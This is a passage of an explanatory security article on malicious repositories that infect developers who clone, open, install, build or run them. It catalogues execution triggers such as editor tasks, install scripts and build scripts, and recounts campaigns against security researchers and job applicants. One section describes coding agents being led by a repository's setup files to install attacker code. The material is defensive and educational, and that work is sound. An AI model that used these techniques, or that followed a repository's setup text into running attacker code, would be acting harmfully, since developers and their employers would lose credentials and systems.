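# Malicious repositories built to compromise developers who clone and run them

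## What a malicious repository is and what it puts at risk

A malicious repository is a code repository that someone has created or altered so that opening, installing, building or running it harms the person who does so. Attackers put these repositories on the sites where programmers share legitimate code, chiefly GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, and give targets a reason to run them. In two well-documented lures, attackers offer security researchers what looks like exploit code for a newly disclosed vulnerability, or pose as recruiters and send job applicants a programming test. Neither attack needs a flaw in the victim's computer, because the attacker's program starts when the victim handles the code as programmers ordinarily do.

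### From download to running program

Tidewatch, an invented example, is a small web application that charts harbour tides. A developer comes across it on GitHub and wants to see it working.

Tidewatch is in a repository, which GitHub's *About repositories* describes as a place to store code, files and each file's revision history. The developer clones it, downloading a full copy that includes every earlier version of every file. Cloning normally runs none of the code. She then opens the README, a text file where, according to GitHub's *Repositories documentation*, authors explain why a project is useful and what others can do with it. Tidewatch's author has put two commands there, one to install the project and one to start it. The developer copies the install command into her terminal.

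That command calls a package manager, a program that downloads other people's code and puts it where the project can use it. Tidewatch has no chart-drawing code of its own. Its author listed ready-made packages for that and many other tasks, and these packages are the project's dependencies. The usual package manager is npm for JavaScript and pip for Python. By default, each fetches packages from a public registry, which for Python is the Python Package Index (PyPI). Dependencies can have dependencies too. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites an earlier finding by Zimmermann and colleagues that anyone who installs an average npm package implicitly trusts 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. The dozen names in Tidewatch's list can therefore bring in hundreds of packages that the developer has never heard of. Some of them run code during installation, before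 she starts Tidewatch.

The second command starts the application, and the tides appear in her browser. If Tidewatch were malicious, they might well still appear while another program ran unseen. Often that program is a remote access trojan, which hides inside something the victim wanted and lets someone elsewhere run commands on the machine and fetch files from it. An infostealer only collects passwords, keys and similar data and sends them out. Plenty of malware does both. YesWeHack's *Don’t eat the ChocoPoCs!* (2026) analyses one example, the Python malware ChocoPoC, which accepts arbitrary commands from its operator and has a separate command for harvesting browser data.

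The payload is the code that does the harm. The execution trigger is the ordinary action that first runs the attacker's code. Depending on the repository, this can be opening the folder in an editor, or installing, building or starting the project.

### Where the definition stops

The definition includes the word "altered" because the owner of a malicious repository may be innocent. Trend Micro describes attackers who gain control of a developer's machine, insert obfuscated JavaScript into that developer's own repositories and rewrite the change history to conceal it. GitHub's *The Octopus Scanner Malware* describes an older case, in which malware looked for projects made with NetBeans, a programming environment, and changed their build files so that every build ran the payload. The owners most likely did not know their projects had been changed. Whether a repository is malicious therefore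 depends on the intent of whoever added the harmful part, and a trustworthy owner is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Three other dangers resemble a malicious repository and need keeping apart from it.

One is a trusted package that an attacker hijacks. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, reported that an attacker pushed a malicious version of elementary-data, a popular PyPI package, to load an infostealer. If Tidewatch had listed that package as a dependency, following the README would have infected the developer's machine, even though nobody had created or altered Tidewatch to hurt her. Tidewatch's author would have been a victim too, because the malicious code was in the package and reached every honest project that pulled in the bad version.

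An attacker can also compromise developers without creating a repository, by registering a package name close to a popular one and waiting for people to mistype it. Bagmar and Saraf give the example of tdqm, two letters swapped from the real tqdm, which appears in over 960 dependency lists on GitHub (a rough count that includes copies of the same project). They also cite an experiment in which Tschacher recorded 45,334 installations of misspelled packages in two weeks.

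The distinction is less clear when an attacker deliberately writes the misspelled package name into a project's README. That repository is malicious even if all its source code is harmless, but the misspelled line alone doesn't show whether it was a mistake or an attack. Bagmar and Saraf base their whole threat model on this possibility. Their attacker edits only the setup documentation and configuration, puts no malicious code in the repository, and relies on the package manager to fetch it from elsewhere.

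Honest code can also be vulnerable. If Tidewatch relies on an old library with a known vulnerability, an outsider may one day use that vulnerability to attack the developer, but running Tidewatch is not itself an attack on her. Bagmar and Saraf count deliberately chosen vulnerable versions among their attacks, but of those attacks this one fits the definition used here least well, because someone still has to come back and exploit the vulnerability.

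Some fake repositories also fall just outside this definition because victims do not have to clone or set up any code to be infected. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of GitHub repos found posing as real software to push malware*, researchers at the security firm Arctic Wolf found 292 repositories that imitated security products, developer tools and games. Each had a README that linked to a download of a finished program, which installed an infostealer.

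### A working exploit that infects its user

Exploit code makes it hard to define a malicious repository, because it is built to attack something. When someone reports a vulnerability, it gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies it in a public catalogue. Researchers then often publish a proof of concept (PoC), a short program that demonstrates that the vulnerability can be exploited. Security testers run PoCs against their customers' systems, with permission, to find out what needs repair. A legitimate PoC may open a remote shell or raise its own privileges on the target, as malware does, so the presence of attack code does not indicate whether its user is in danger.

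*SecurePoC* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2025) calls a proof of concept malicious if it attacks its users "instead of or in addition to" the system that the user has specified. By this definition, an exploit that works perfectly against that system is still malicious if it also attacks the user.

ChocoPoC's operators published at least seven repositories with exploits for real vulnerabilities, most of them prominent. UT Austin RSOC's *The exploit was real. The trap was hiding in its dependencies* (2026) reports that the exploit code ran as advertised, but installation also fetched a package that depended on a second package, which contained the code that brought in the trojan. A researcher who checked only whether the exploit worked would have considered the repository safe.

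GitHub's rules similarly permit content for research into vulnerabilities, malware and exploits, but forbid using its platform to deliver malicious executables in support of unlawful attacks. Code that breaks into a test server can stay unless it also contains a trojan that targets the people who run it.

El Yadmani and colleagues collected 20,423 distinct repositories with exploits for vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2024 and estimated that 508 of them, about 2.5%, were likely malicious. They searched the files for compiled programs, fixed internet addresses and encoded blocks of data. The figure probably misses attacks like ChocoPoC, in which the only malicious content in the repository is one line naming a bad package. It could also be too high, because honest exploits contain many of the same things.

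### A repository with no payload in it

Attackers often keep the payload outside the repository, on a server or in a package, and the project fetches it at run time. This practice is known as staging. In a February report, Microsoft (2026) described repositories that posed as ordinary web projects and job tests. It found three execution triggers, each of which made the project download JavaScript from an attacker's server and run it in memory. The repository held only a small loader, disguised in one variant as a widely used JavaScript library.

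The Hacker News reports that GitLab banned 131 accounts that distributed malicious projects linked to Contagious Interview, a long-running campaign of fake developer job interviews attributed to North Korea. According to GitLab's figures, the attackers kept their payloads on legitimate outside services in more than 80% of the cases.

Such a repository is malicious under the definition, which depends on what happens to the person who runs the project, not on what the files contain. A drawback of this definition is that nobody can establish from the files alone that a repository is safe if those files fetch code from elsewhere. Whoever controls the server chooses what to send and can change it at any time. In the campaign that Microsoft describes, the server could answer an infected machine's first contacts with only an identification number and send code later, so a test run in which nothing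 bad happens is also weak evidence of safety.

### What a developer's machine exposes

On an ordinary desktop computer, access to files depends largely on the user's account. A program that a developer starts can read most of the files she can, including her cloud credentials, even if it has no need for them. To reach those files, an attacker only has to get the program started.

Developers keep an unusual amount of sensitive data within that reach. Projects commonly store passwords for databases and outside services in environment files or pass them to programs as environment variables, which are named values that any program can look up when it starts. One variant in the February campaign sent all of these variables to the attacker as soon as the application's server started. Microsoft (2026), writing in March about Contagious Interview, lists a wider range of stolen data, from signing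 keys to password manager files, and describes malware that also recorded keystrokes, took screenshots and copied the clipboard.

| On the machine | What a thief can do with it | Theft or targeting described by |
|---|---|---|
| API tokens, cloud and database credentials | Use the services, read the data or start servers in the developer's name | Microsoft |
| Browser cookies and saved passwords | Enter accounts, in the case of a live session cookie often without a password | YesWeHack |
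| Source code and documents | Look for further secrets and for weaknesses in the product | Microsoft |
| Signing keys | Release software that other machines accept as genuine | Microsoft |
| Cryptocurrency wallet keys and recovery phrases | Move the money, usually for good | Microsoft |
| Command history | Learn server names, and any password typed as part of a command | YesWeHack |

Encryption gives this data only limited protection. A stolen password-manager database is of little use without its master password, but malware that records keystrokes can capture it when the owner types it. Browsers also encrypt saved passwords, but ChocoPoC includes routines that decrypt them on the victim's machine.

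The money in cryptocurrency wallets is the attacker's quickest gain. VOA's *How North Korea turns job interviews into cyber traps* summarises a joint warning in which seven agencies estimate that at least $10.71 million in cryptocurrency was sent to North Korea in about eight months. Employers may face a larger risk, because developers can often change a company's source code and have access to the automated systems that build and deploy it. Microsoft says a compromised developer machine can give attackers access to those systems and the production infrastructure behind them. A job applicant who runs a malicious interview test on a work laptop therefore puts their current employer at risk.

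Attacks on security researchers also put their customers' secrets at risk. YesWeHack points out that researchers routinely run untrusted code, often with elevated privileges, on machines where they handle customers' credentials and confidential reports. Those reports can describe exactly how to get into a customer's network.

### When an agent does the setup

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Cursor or GitHub Copilot, is a language model that can read files and run commands to carry out a programming task. The program around the model, called the harness, gives it files, runs the commands it proposes and controls when the user is asked for approval. In their experiments, Bagmar and Saraf told agents that the user had just cloned a project and wanted the agent to read its files, install all dependencies in a virtual environment and check that the main module loaded. This plain setup request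 contained no hint about security. A virtual environment separates one project's Python packages from another's, but it does not block those packages from accessing the developer's files. The agent also installs them with the developer's own permissions.

An attacker can therefore still reach everything in the table above when the developer types one sentence to an agent instead of two commands from a README. Using an agent changes who reads the instructions and who might notice that something is wrong. Which parts of the attack still work, and does the model or the harness stop the attacker's code before it runs?

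## When a repository's code runs: cloning, opening, installing, building and starting

The step that first runs the attacker's code determines how long a developer has to notice the attack. Opening, installing, building and starting a project all have documented ways to run its code, but cloning does not. Legitimate projects rely on these features daily. The code nearly always runs under the account of the user who performed the step.

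### Cloning

Git, the program that does the cloning, automatically runs scripts called hooks at set moments, for instance to check the formatting of a change before recording it. Hooks would be useful to an attacker if cloning copied them. By default, Git looks for them in a hidden folder named `.git`, where it also keeps the project's history and settings. When the developer clones Tidewatch, Git makes a new `.git` folder on her machine and downloads the history into it, but not the author's hooks or settings. Tidewatch's own files go into the project folder and do nothing until another program reads or runs them.

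This protection covers only cloning. A recruiter who sends the project as a ZIP archive can include a complete `.git` folder, including hooks, and the developer's next routine Git command may run one. Many legitimate JavaScript projects also enable shared hooks during installation, so a script that was inactive after cloning runs when the developer first commits a change.

Flaws in Git and its helper programs have occasionally let a repository run code during the clone itself. The Hacker News (2026) describes one from 2020 in Git Credential Manager Core, which stores Git passwords. Windows can look for a program in the current folder before it searches the system's program folders, so the credential manager could run a file named `git.exe` from the repository's top level instead of the real Git. This happened during a recursive clone, which also downloads any other repositories that the project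 includes. In 2024 Git's developers fixed another flaw that needed a recursive clone, CVE-2024-32002. A crafted repository could make Git write a file into a `.git` folder, where it ran as a hook before the clone finished.

Updates fixed both flaws, so cloning with a current version of Git is reasonably safe. Attackers also have little reason to look for a new flaw of this kind when they can use a documented feature to run code at the next step.

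### Opening the folder

Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's free code editor, lets a project define tasks, which are commands that a developer would otherwise type by hand. One task might compile the program and another might run its tests. The project stores these definitions in `.vscode/tasks.json`, so everyone who clones the repository gets a copy.

A task normally waits until someone picks it from a menu. Its author can instead tell VS Code to run it as soon as the folder opens, which is handy for a program that should always be running during development. This harmless version for Tidewatch prints one line of text:

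```json
{
  "version": "2.0.0",
  "tasks": [
    {
      "label": "Greeting",
      "type": "shell",
      "command": "echo The Tidewatch folder is open",
      "runOptions": { "runOn": "folderOpen" }
    }
  ]
}
```

The `command` entry is the text VS Code passes to the shell, the program that carries out typed commands. The `runOn` entry makes the task start automatically. If VS Code allows the task to run, the greeting appears in a terminal panel. The command could instead download and run a program, and VS Code cannot distinguish between the two.

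Attackers have used VS Code tasks in fake job interviews. OpenSourceMalware's *DPRK Contagious Interview Malware Weaponizes Microsoft VSCode Tasks* describes a campaign that asked candidates only to "take a look at the code" and suggest fixes. The task's display options hid the terminal panel. The Hacker News reported a related case in which the command also kept running after the victim closed the editor. A candidate could therefore infect her machine without starting the application she had agreed to review.

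### The workspace trust question

VS Code's main protection against such tasks is workspace trust, a one-time decision on whether the files in a folder may run code. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* (2021), a blog post from the feature's first weeks, explains why the prompt asks whether the developer trusts the files' authors. The editor can't tell whether code is malicious or where it came from, but the developer may know. Microsoft promised that once the developer answers yes, "we're not going to bug you again".

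When a developer trusts a folder, VS Code adds it to a list of trusted folders but does not record what the files contained at the time. A task in that folder can therefore run whenever the developer reopens it, without another prompt, even if the author added the task in an update after the developer had agreed. OpenSourceMalware found that the interview campaign relied on this for persistence, restarting the malware each time the victim reopened the project.

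Trust also extends to subfolders. If the developer has already trusted the folder where she keeps all her projects, VS Code treats Tidewatch as trusted as soon as she clones it there. Microsoft's current documentation, *Workspace Trust*, suggests keeping two parent folders, one for trusted repositories and one for code under evaluation. This summer Microsoft removed VS Code's Trust Parent button, which was beside the ordinary Trust button, because people could easily click it by mistake.

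VS Code opens untrusted folders in Restricted Mode. The developer can still read and edit the files, but the editor disables or limits AI agents, terminals, tasks, debugging, extensions and some of the project's settings. It restricts terminals because a shell may run code it finds in the current folder. It restricts project settings because some contain the path of a program for the editor to run, such as a linter, which checks code for common mistakes. An attacker could point that path at a malicious file in the repository. Restricted Mode can't control a malicious extension the developer has already installed, and it has no effect on a terminal outside the editor.

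Microsoft changed two defaults in 2026:

- **Automatic tasks are now off.** Microsoft's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026), the notes for a release of 4 February, announced that `task.allowAutomaticTasks` now defaults to off instead of on. A folder-open task no longer starts by itself just because the developer trusts the folder.
- **New folders open in Restricted Mode.** According to Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.126* (2026), released on 24 June, VS Code no longer greets the developer with a dialog that she has to answer before she can look at the files. It shows a banner instead, and she can grant trust when she is ready.

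With both defaults in place, the Tidewatch task does not run when a developer first opens the folder. For it to run, she would have to trust the folder, and something would have to turn automatic tasks back on. Microsoft tells users who want the old behaviour to change their own user settings. The release notes do not cover whether a repository's settings file could turn automatic tasks back on in a trusted folder, so it is safest to assume that trusting the folder might still be enough for the task to run.

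Before the change to automatic tasks, there was some disagreement about whether it would help. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code team member blames user trust decisions in repo based attacks* (2026) quoted a VS Code developer, Tyriar, who argued that workspace trust already provided the protection and that the victims had clicked through it. He added that turning off automatic tasks could still leave people exposed if they trusted a malicious folder, because the editor and its extensions run project code for autocomplete, compilation and tests. Microsoft released the new default a day after the article appeared.

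Tyriar is right that other routes remain. For example, an editor's Rust support usually compiles and runs a trusted project's build scripts to analyze its code. But the folder-open task was the easiest route, because it needed no extension and ran any command its author wrote.

The new banner helps a developer who only wants to read the code. It helps less when she has to get Tidewatch working, because VS Code asks again whether she trusts the folder when she opens a terminal or starts the debugger, and an interview candidate with a deadline will probably say yes.

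### Cursor and other editors

Cursor, an AI code editor built on VS Code, has weaker defaults. In September 2025, Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* reported that the security firm Oasis Security had warned that Cursor ships with workspace trust off. Workspace trust was still off by default in September 2026, according to Cursor's *Agent Security*. A developer who opens Tidewatch in Cursor therefore gets no trust prompt and no Restricted Mode unless she or her employer has turned the feature on.

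Whether a folder-open task then runs depends on the setting for automatic tasks, which Cursor's security documentation does not cover. A Cursor build from May 2026 was still based on VS Code 1.105, four releases before Microsoft turned automatic tasks off by default. Cursor users can't assume they have the new default and should check the setting.

Turning on workspace trust in Cursor has a drawback, because Restricted Mode breaks the AI features. Cursor recommends using a basic text editor for untrusted repositories. This is sound advice, but following it means giving up the tool developers chose just when they are trying to understand unfamiliar code.

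Some other editors also read VS Code's task file. Zed blocks those tasks in its own Restricted Mode, according to Zed's *Worktree Trust*. Before version 1.69.0, Eclipse Theia, a framework for building editors, had a flaw that could let a repository's tasks run without workspace trust, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Theia/Task package* (2026). A repository that is safe to open in VS Code may therefore not be safe to open in another editor.

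### A planted git.exe

Opening a folder can also run code by accident. Editors call Git in the background to check whether a folder is a repository. On Windows, Cursor looked for Git in several places, including the opened folder. If it found a file named `git.exe` there, it ran the file without warning, with the user's permissions, and reran it at intervals while the project was open.

The security firm Mindgard reported the problem to Cursor in December 2025. To demonstrate it, Mindgard renamed the Windows calculator to `git.exe` and put it in a repository, and calculator windows kept opening. The Hacker News reported that Mindgard published the details in July 2026, after seven months without a fix. *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as high severity.

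Cursor first responded in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* that Mindgard's report was out of scope for its bug bounty. Under Cursor's "shared responsibility model", customers decide which repositories to bring into their environment. Cursor did apologise for its slow communication with Mindgard. A staff member later confirmed in the Cursor forum thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* that Cursor had changed how it finds Git and that a planted `git.exe` no longer runs when a folder opens.

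The shared responsibility argument is weak here. Customers can only judge a repository sensibly if they can look at it before its code runs, and the flaw prevented this for anyone who looked with Cursor. It is also unclear whether workspace trust, the remedy Cursor offered at the time, would have helped, because Mindgard did not test whether Cursor searched for Git before or after the trust check. The order matters because another firm, Cymulate, found that GitHub's command-line coding agent ran a planted `git.exe` before displaying its trust prompt.

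### Installing

Installation can also run an attacker's code, which may come from a package outside the repository. An npm package can have install scripts, which npm runs automatically before, during or after it installs the package. Honest package developers use them to compile parts written in another language or to download a prebuilt program for the user's operating system.

For most of npm's history, these scripts ran automatically for every package, including indirect dependencies. Recent versions also hid the output of dependencies' scripts unless one failed, so the developer saw little more than a progress indicator and a summary. The security firm Socket, which sells protection against malicious packages, estimates that almost every worm and credential stealer on the npm registry since late 2025 ran at install time.

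npm version 12 changed this. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm, which GitHub owns, would no longer run dependencies' install scripts unless the project explicitly allowed them. The block extends to packages that have no script but contain a file that makes npm compile them. A blog post by Robert dates the release to 8 July 2026. According to the documentation from npm, an installation now skips the scripts without comment and finishes with a list of the packages whose scripts it skipped. The developer can then approve the ones she needs. Version 12 also refuses dependencies that come directly from a Git repository unless the user permits them.

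The new default protects honest projects better than it protects people from malicious ones. As Robert points out, npm still runs the project's own install scripts. If the developer runs `npm install` inside Tidewatch, npm treats Tidewatch as her own project, even though a stranger wrote it. npm also keeps the approvals in the `allowScripts` field of `package.json`, the file that lists the project's dependencies. Whoever made the repository wrote that file too, and could presumably approve a malicious dependency in advance.

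A developer can close both gaps by adding `--ignore-scripts` to the install command. npm then skips the project's own scripts as well as those of its dependencies. Some packages will not work until she runs the skipped scripts herself.

Other JavaScript package managers restricted install scripts earlier. Robert reports that pnpm has blocked dependencies' scripts since January 2025 and that, since April 2026, it has also delayed installing new package versions until 24 hours after their release by default. The delay gives others time to notice a malicious release, but it doesn't stop a malicious package that has been in the registry for a week. Bun runs install scripts only for packages on a trusted list.

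In Python, the risk of installing a package depends on its form. A wheel is already built, so pip installs it by copying files into place. A source distribution must be built first, so pip runs either the package's `setup.py`, which is an ordinary Python program, or a build backend, the build tool named in the package's configuration. Either can run any code the package's author chooses. pip prints a line about building the package but doesn't ask for permission.

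The option `--only-binary :all:` stops pip from installing source distributions from the registry. It helps little when the README tells the developer to install the repository itself, as many do, because pip then has to build the project from the cloned files. The option also still allows malicious wheels, which run no code during installation but run it as soon as the project imports them.

Rust combines installation and building. Its package manager, Cargo, downloads a project's dependencies and compiles them along with the project. If a package has a build script, usually a file named `build.rs`, Cargo compiles and runs it first. Authors use build scripts to generate code or find libraries on the user's machine. Cargo runs them for every dependency that has one, under the user's account and without asking for confirmation, and has no general option to disable them.

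### Building

Compiled languages need a build step, which turns source code into a program the computer can run. Many projects in C and similar languages describe this step in a Makefile, which lists named targets, such as `test` or `install`, and the shell commands that the `make` program should run for each one. A target that is supposed to compile Tidewatch can also contain any other command.

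`make` normally prints each command as it runs it, but a large build prints hundreds of long lines faster than anyone can read them, and a Makefile's author can turn off printing for any command.

Makefiles can also give an attacker more than the user's ordinary permissions, which is rare. READMEs often end with `sudo make install`, which copies the finished program into the system's folders. `sudo` runs `make` with administrator rights, so every command in the `install` target, and in any target it depends on, can change the operating system or read other users' files.

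Visual Studio, a larger Microsoft development environment separate from VS Code, has build events, which are commands in the project file that run before or after compilation, typically to copy a file to where the program expects it. When the user presses Build, the commands run under her account, and their output appears among the other build messages. Someone who reads all of Tidewatch's source code but skips the project file would miss these commands. The malware that infected NetBeans projects exploited the same oversight.

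### Starting

Starting an application runs its code, so no package manager or editor can block this trigger and still let the developer see Tidewatch work. The attacker then only has to put the malicious code where a developer skimming the repository won't look.

A configuration file is one such place. In many JavaScript web frameworks it is a program that the framework runs every time it starts or builds the application, though many people expect it to contain only options, such as a port number or a colour scheme. Code in that file runs before the first page appears in the browser.

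The campaign that Microsoft described in February put malicious code in two other places. One was a disguised library, which The Hacker News identifies as an altered copy of `jquery.min.js`, a file from the jQuery library for web pages. Reviewers rarely read such files because they are compressed into a few unreadable lines. This code ran when the developer started the development server, a local copy of the application for testing. In another variant, the loader was in a module of the application's back end (the server code behind the web page) and ran when the victim started the back end.

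The altered library could do more damage than it could have in a browser, which gives the code in a web page no general access to the user's files. It ran in Node.js, which executes JavaScript outside the browser with the user's own permissions. Someone who recognised the file name would have expected harmless page effects, but the code could search the whole home folder.

Developers can also start a project without meaning to. Running its tests loads its code. In Python, importing a module runs every instruction at the module's top level. The setup request that Bagmar and Saraf gave to coding agents included a check that the main module loaded, which executes part of the project even though it sounds like an inspection.

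### How the triggers combine

Some attackers use more than one trigger. The Hacker News describes an interview repository that included a malicious npm dependency and JavaScript that fetched further malware as fallbacks for its VS Code task. A candidate who had turned off automatic tasks could still have infected her machine by installing or running the project. Each setting in the table below therefore stops only the trigger in its own row.

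| Trigger | What the user has to do | Visible warning | Setting that disables it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Clone the repository; code runs only through a flaw in Git or a helper program | None | None; updates to Git remove known flaws |
| Folder-open task in VS Code | Open the folder, trust it and have automatic tasks on | Restricted Mode banner since version 1.126, a dialog before that | `task.allowAutomaticTasks` set to off, the default since version 1.109 |
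| Folder-open task in Cursor | Open the folder with automatic tasks on | None by default | `task.allowAutomaticTasks` set to off; `security.workspace.trust.enabled` set to true adds the trust question |
| Install scripts of npm dependencies | Install the project; since npm 12 the project must also allow the scripts | Since npm 12, a closing list of skipped scripts | Blocked by default since npm 12; `--ignore-scripts` also overrides approvals in the project |
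| The npm project's own install scripts | Install the project | None | `--ignore-scripts` |
| `setup.py` or a Python build backend | Install a source distribution or the repository itself | A line about building, with no question | `--only-binary :all:` for packages from the registry |
| Rust's `build.rs` | Build or run the project | Ordinary compiler messages | No general switch |
| Makefile target | Run `make` | Printed commands, unless the author hides them | None |
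| Visual Studio build event | Press Build | Ordinary build messages | No general switch |
| Configuration file, server module or altered library | Start the application, or in some cases build or test it | None | None |

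## Fake exploit repositories aimed at security researchers

An execution trigger only helps an attacker if someone has a reason to handle the repository. Security researchers often have one when a serious vulnerability is announced. Their employers and customers want to know within hours whether attackers can get into their systems, and the quickest way to find out may be to run an exploit that a stranger has just posted on GitHub.

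### Why researchers run strangers' exploits

YesWeHack builds scanners that check its customers' systems for newly disclosed vulnerabilities. When a critical flaw affects many machines on the internet, its researchers try to finish a scanner before criminals exploit the flaw on a large scale. Like most companies in this business, YesWeHack starts from exploits that other people have shared. Detection engineers, who write the rules that recognise an attack, work under the same time pressure. In *The PoC Pollution Problem*, h0wdy and hrbrmstr (2025) describe pulling repositories on the morning of a disclosure.

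Security teams also rush to test exploits because they want recognition. *The Wild West of Proof of Concept Exploit Code (PoC)*, by Vlad O and Daniel C, describes teams that scrape GitHub for a new CVE number, test what they find and, if it works, announce it on the company blog. The two researchers, who work at the bank Santander, include themselves among the people who rush to look into a big vulnerability.

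The Metasploit framework and the Exploit-DB database are safer sources of exploits because their maintainers check what they offer. But El Yadmani and colleagues point out that these don't cover every CVE. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, have to demonstrate that a weakness is exploitable, not just report it. They therefore turn to GitHub, where nobody vets exploits, and may judge a repository by its stars and the number of people who have copied it.

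Code that would alarm most programmers doesn't alarm security researchers, because real exploits contain attack code too. A fake from July 2024 took advantage of this. The security firm Qualys had just disclosed regreSSHion, a flaw in OpenSSH, the program that many people use to log in to remote servers. A few days later, Vlad O and Daniel C found someone offering an exploit for it. The archive contained plausible source code, compiled programs for several kinds of processor and a list of 2.6 million internet addresses to attack, all of which could belong to a real attack tool. The two researchers became suspicious partly because the compiled programs were so large. The source code was a decoy, and when they took the programs apart they found a remote access trojan.

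Many people seem to run such code without checking it. El Yadmani and colleagues cite an experiment in which the researcher Curtis Brazzell used a decoy exploit on GitHub and found that a remarkably high number of people ran it. According to Vlad O and Daniel C, the preliminary finding of Andy Gill's similar HoneyPoC project was that people "will run anything blindly". Some of those people may have used an isolated machine, so the number of runs may overstate how many people would have lost data to a real trojan.

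An attacker who compromises a security researcher may gain access to customers' credentials and reports, as well as exploits for undisclosed, unpatched vulnerabilities. Researchers also build tools that other testers use, so compromising one researcher may let the attacker reach many more people.

### The 2021 collaboration offers

In January 2021, Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks government-backed attackers, exposed a campaign against security researchers that had run for several months. *New campaign targeting security researchers* (Weidemann, 2021) attributed it to a government-backed group in North Korea. Microsoft, which had detected one of the attacks in progress, attributed the campaign with high confidence to a North Korean state group it then called ZINC.

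The attackers built a reputation before they sent anyone code. They ran a research blog that analysed known vulnerabilities and included guest posts by real researchers, who didn't know who ran it. They also ran several Twitter accounts that promoted one another. On 14 January they shared a video of what they claimed was a working exploit for a flaw in Windows Defender. When viewers pointed out that it was fake, the attackers used a second account to insist that it was real.

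Once in contact with a researcher, the attackers asked to work together on a vulnerability, then sent a Visual Studio project containing a malicious library and source code for the exploit. When the researcher compiled the project, a build event ran the library, and the malware immediately contacted the attackers' servers.

Alejandro Caceres, who owned the security firm Hyperion Gray, opened one of these projects. The Stack reports that he did so in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from his real one, so it did no serious harm. He was still frustrated that he had been fooled by someone a friend had vetted, and he offered a $20,000 reward in response.

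The group apparently aimed to steal exploits for undisclosed vulnerabilities and use them against further targets, according to The Hacker News (2021). It may already have had at least one such exploit. Several researchers' machines were infected after they merely followed a link to the blog, despite running fully updated versions of Windows 10 and Chrome, and Google couldn't establish how. After the group was exposed, it set up a new website for a fake security company, SecuriElite, that offered penetration tests, according to a 31 March update in INCIBE's *Campaign targeting cybersecurity researchers detected* (2021).

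### MUT-1244

The 2021 attackers had to win over each researcher individually, but three years later another attacker published repositories and waited for people to find them. Datadog Security Labs' *Getting a taste of your own medicine* (2024) calls this attacker MUT-1244 (short for "mysterious unattributed threat") and lists 49 repositories, most posing as exploits for known vulnerabilities.

Dozens of GitHub accounts published the fake exploit repositories. Most of the accounts dated from October or November 2024 and had machine-generated profile pictures and no legitimate activity. They starred and copied one another's projects, which inflated the numbers that testers use to judge a repository. Feedly and Vulnmon, two services that gather information about vulnerabilities, automatically listed several of the repositories because of their names. A researcher could therefore reach a malicious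 exploit from a legitimate page about the vulnerability, although neither service vouches for the exploits it lists.

This campaign can't have relied much on urgency, because one of the vulnerabilities dates from 2001 and several others from 2019 and 2020. A tester who finds an old server on a customer's network needs an old exploit and may have few to choose from. Some of the repositories weren't for exploits, including one for a tool that removes watermarks from PDF files.

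All the repositories delivered the same payload, but the attacker hid the code that fetched or unpacked it in four different places:

- in the middle of a 45,000-line script of the kind that prepares a program for compilation, next to an exploit that probably worked
- inside a PDF or other binary file, from which the fake exploit extracted it
- in a block of encoded text that the attacker had added to someone else's genuine exploit
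- in an npm package on the project's list of dependencies

The payload mined cryptocurrency, gave the attacker continuing access to the machine and uploaded data to a file-sharing service. That data included environment variables, cloud credentials and the private SSH keys that developers use to log in to servers.

The victims are better documented here than in most such cases because the attacker left access tokens in the malware that could be used to list and download the stolen files. Datadog Security Labs concluded that the attacker had compromised dozens of people, mostly security researchers and red teamers (people who simulate attacks on their own employer or a customer). It confirmed that a number of them had cloned and run the malicious repositories. Elsewhere in the same report, it puts the number of victims in the hundreds. The larger figure may include people who fell for the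 attacker's other scheme, a phishing email about a fake processor update, prepared for 2,758 academic addresses.

The biggest theft was probably from other criminals. A repository called yawpp claimed to check whether WordPress login details were valid, which would be useful to someone with a list of stolen passwords. The attacker used it to collect more than 390,000 credentials. Datadog didn't test whether the credentials worked, but assessed with high confidence that the people who lost them had probably obtained them illegally.

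### Webrat

Kaspersky's *From cheats to exploits* describes a cruder campaign, which the Russian security company discovered in October 2025 and which began no later than September. Its operators had previously disguised the Webrat trojan as pirated software and as cheats for games such as Roblox and Counter-Strike. In this campaign, they put it in 15 GitHub repositories presented as containing exploits for recent vulnerabilities. Only some of these vulnerabilities already had a public exploit.

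Each repository's description included an overview of the vulnerability, a list of affected systems, instructions for installing and using the exploit, and advice on reducing the risk. The descriptions all had the same structure and gave almost identical advice, so Kaspersky concluded that a machine had probably written them.

Exploit repositories often fail to work even when they aren't malicious, so failure is a poor warning sign. VulnCheck, a company that collects and tests exploits, reports that fake AI-written exploits are now common for high-profile vulnerabilities, and that its team most often rejects a GitHub repository because it contains no exploit code. h0wdy and hrbrmstr also complain about the large number of broken AI-written exploits. A researcher who has already tried three useless exploits that day may blame a fourth failure on sloppiness rather than suspect an attack.

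The repository used to spread Webrat contained no exploit. A download link in the description led to a password-protected archive in the same repository. The archive held an empty file whose name contained the password, a corrupted decoy library, the malicious program, and a one-line script to start it. The program gained administrator rights, switched off Windows Defender, and downloaded and started Webrat. The trojan can steal from cryptocurrency wallets and from Telegram, Discord and Steam accounts, log keystrokes, and record the screen, webcam and microphone.

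Webrat is a borderline case of a malicious repository because its victims run a finished program and have no project to install or build. It still qualifies because the archive is part of the repository and victims run the program believing it is the project's exploit.

### ChocoPoC step by step

On 25 June 2026, researchers at YesWeHack received a GitHub notification that a user had suggested two exploits they could turn into a detection template for Nuclei, an open-source vulnerability scanner. They had just published another Nuclei template. Before running anything, they checked the code, its authors and every dependency.

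The second exploit, for a flaw in an add-on to the website software Joomla, required an unfamiliar Python package called frint. The repository's owner had joined GitHub two weeks earlier, and frint had been on PyPI for about a month. Frint in turn required skytext, another new package, which promised colourful text in the terminal but contained a compiled library that nobody could simply read. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, found nothing wrong with it. The researchers took the library apart anyway and, with the French security firm Sekoia, worked out what would have happened to someone less careful:

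1. The researcher clones the repository and reads the exploit. The visible code is almost entirely harmless to her own machine.
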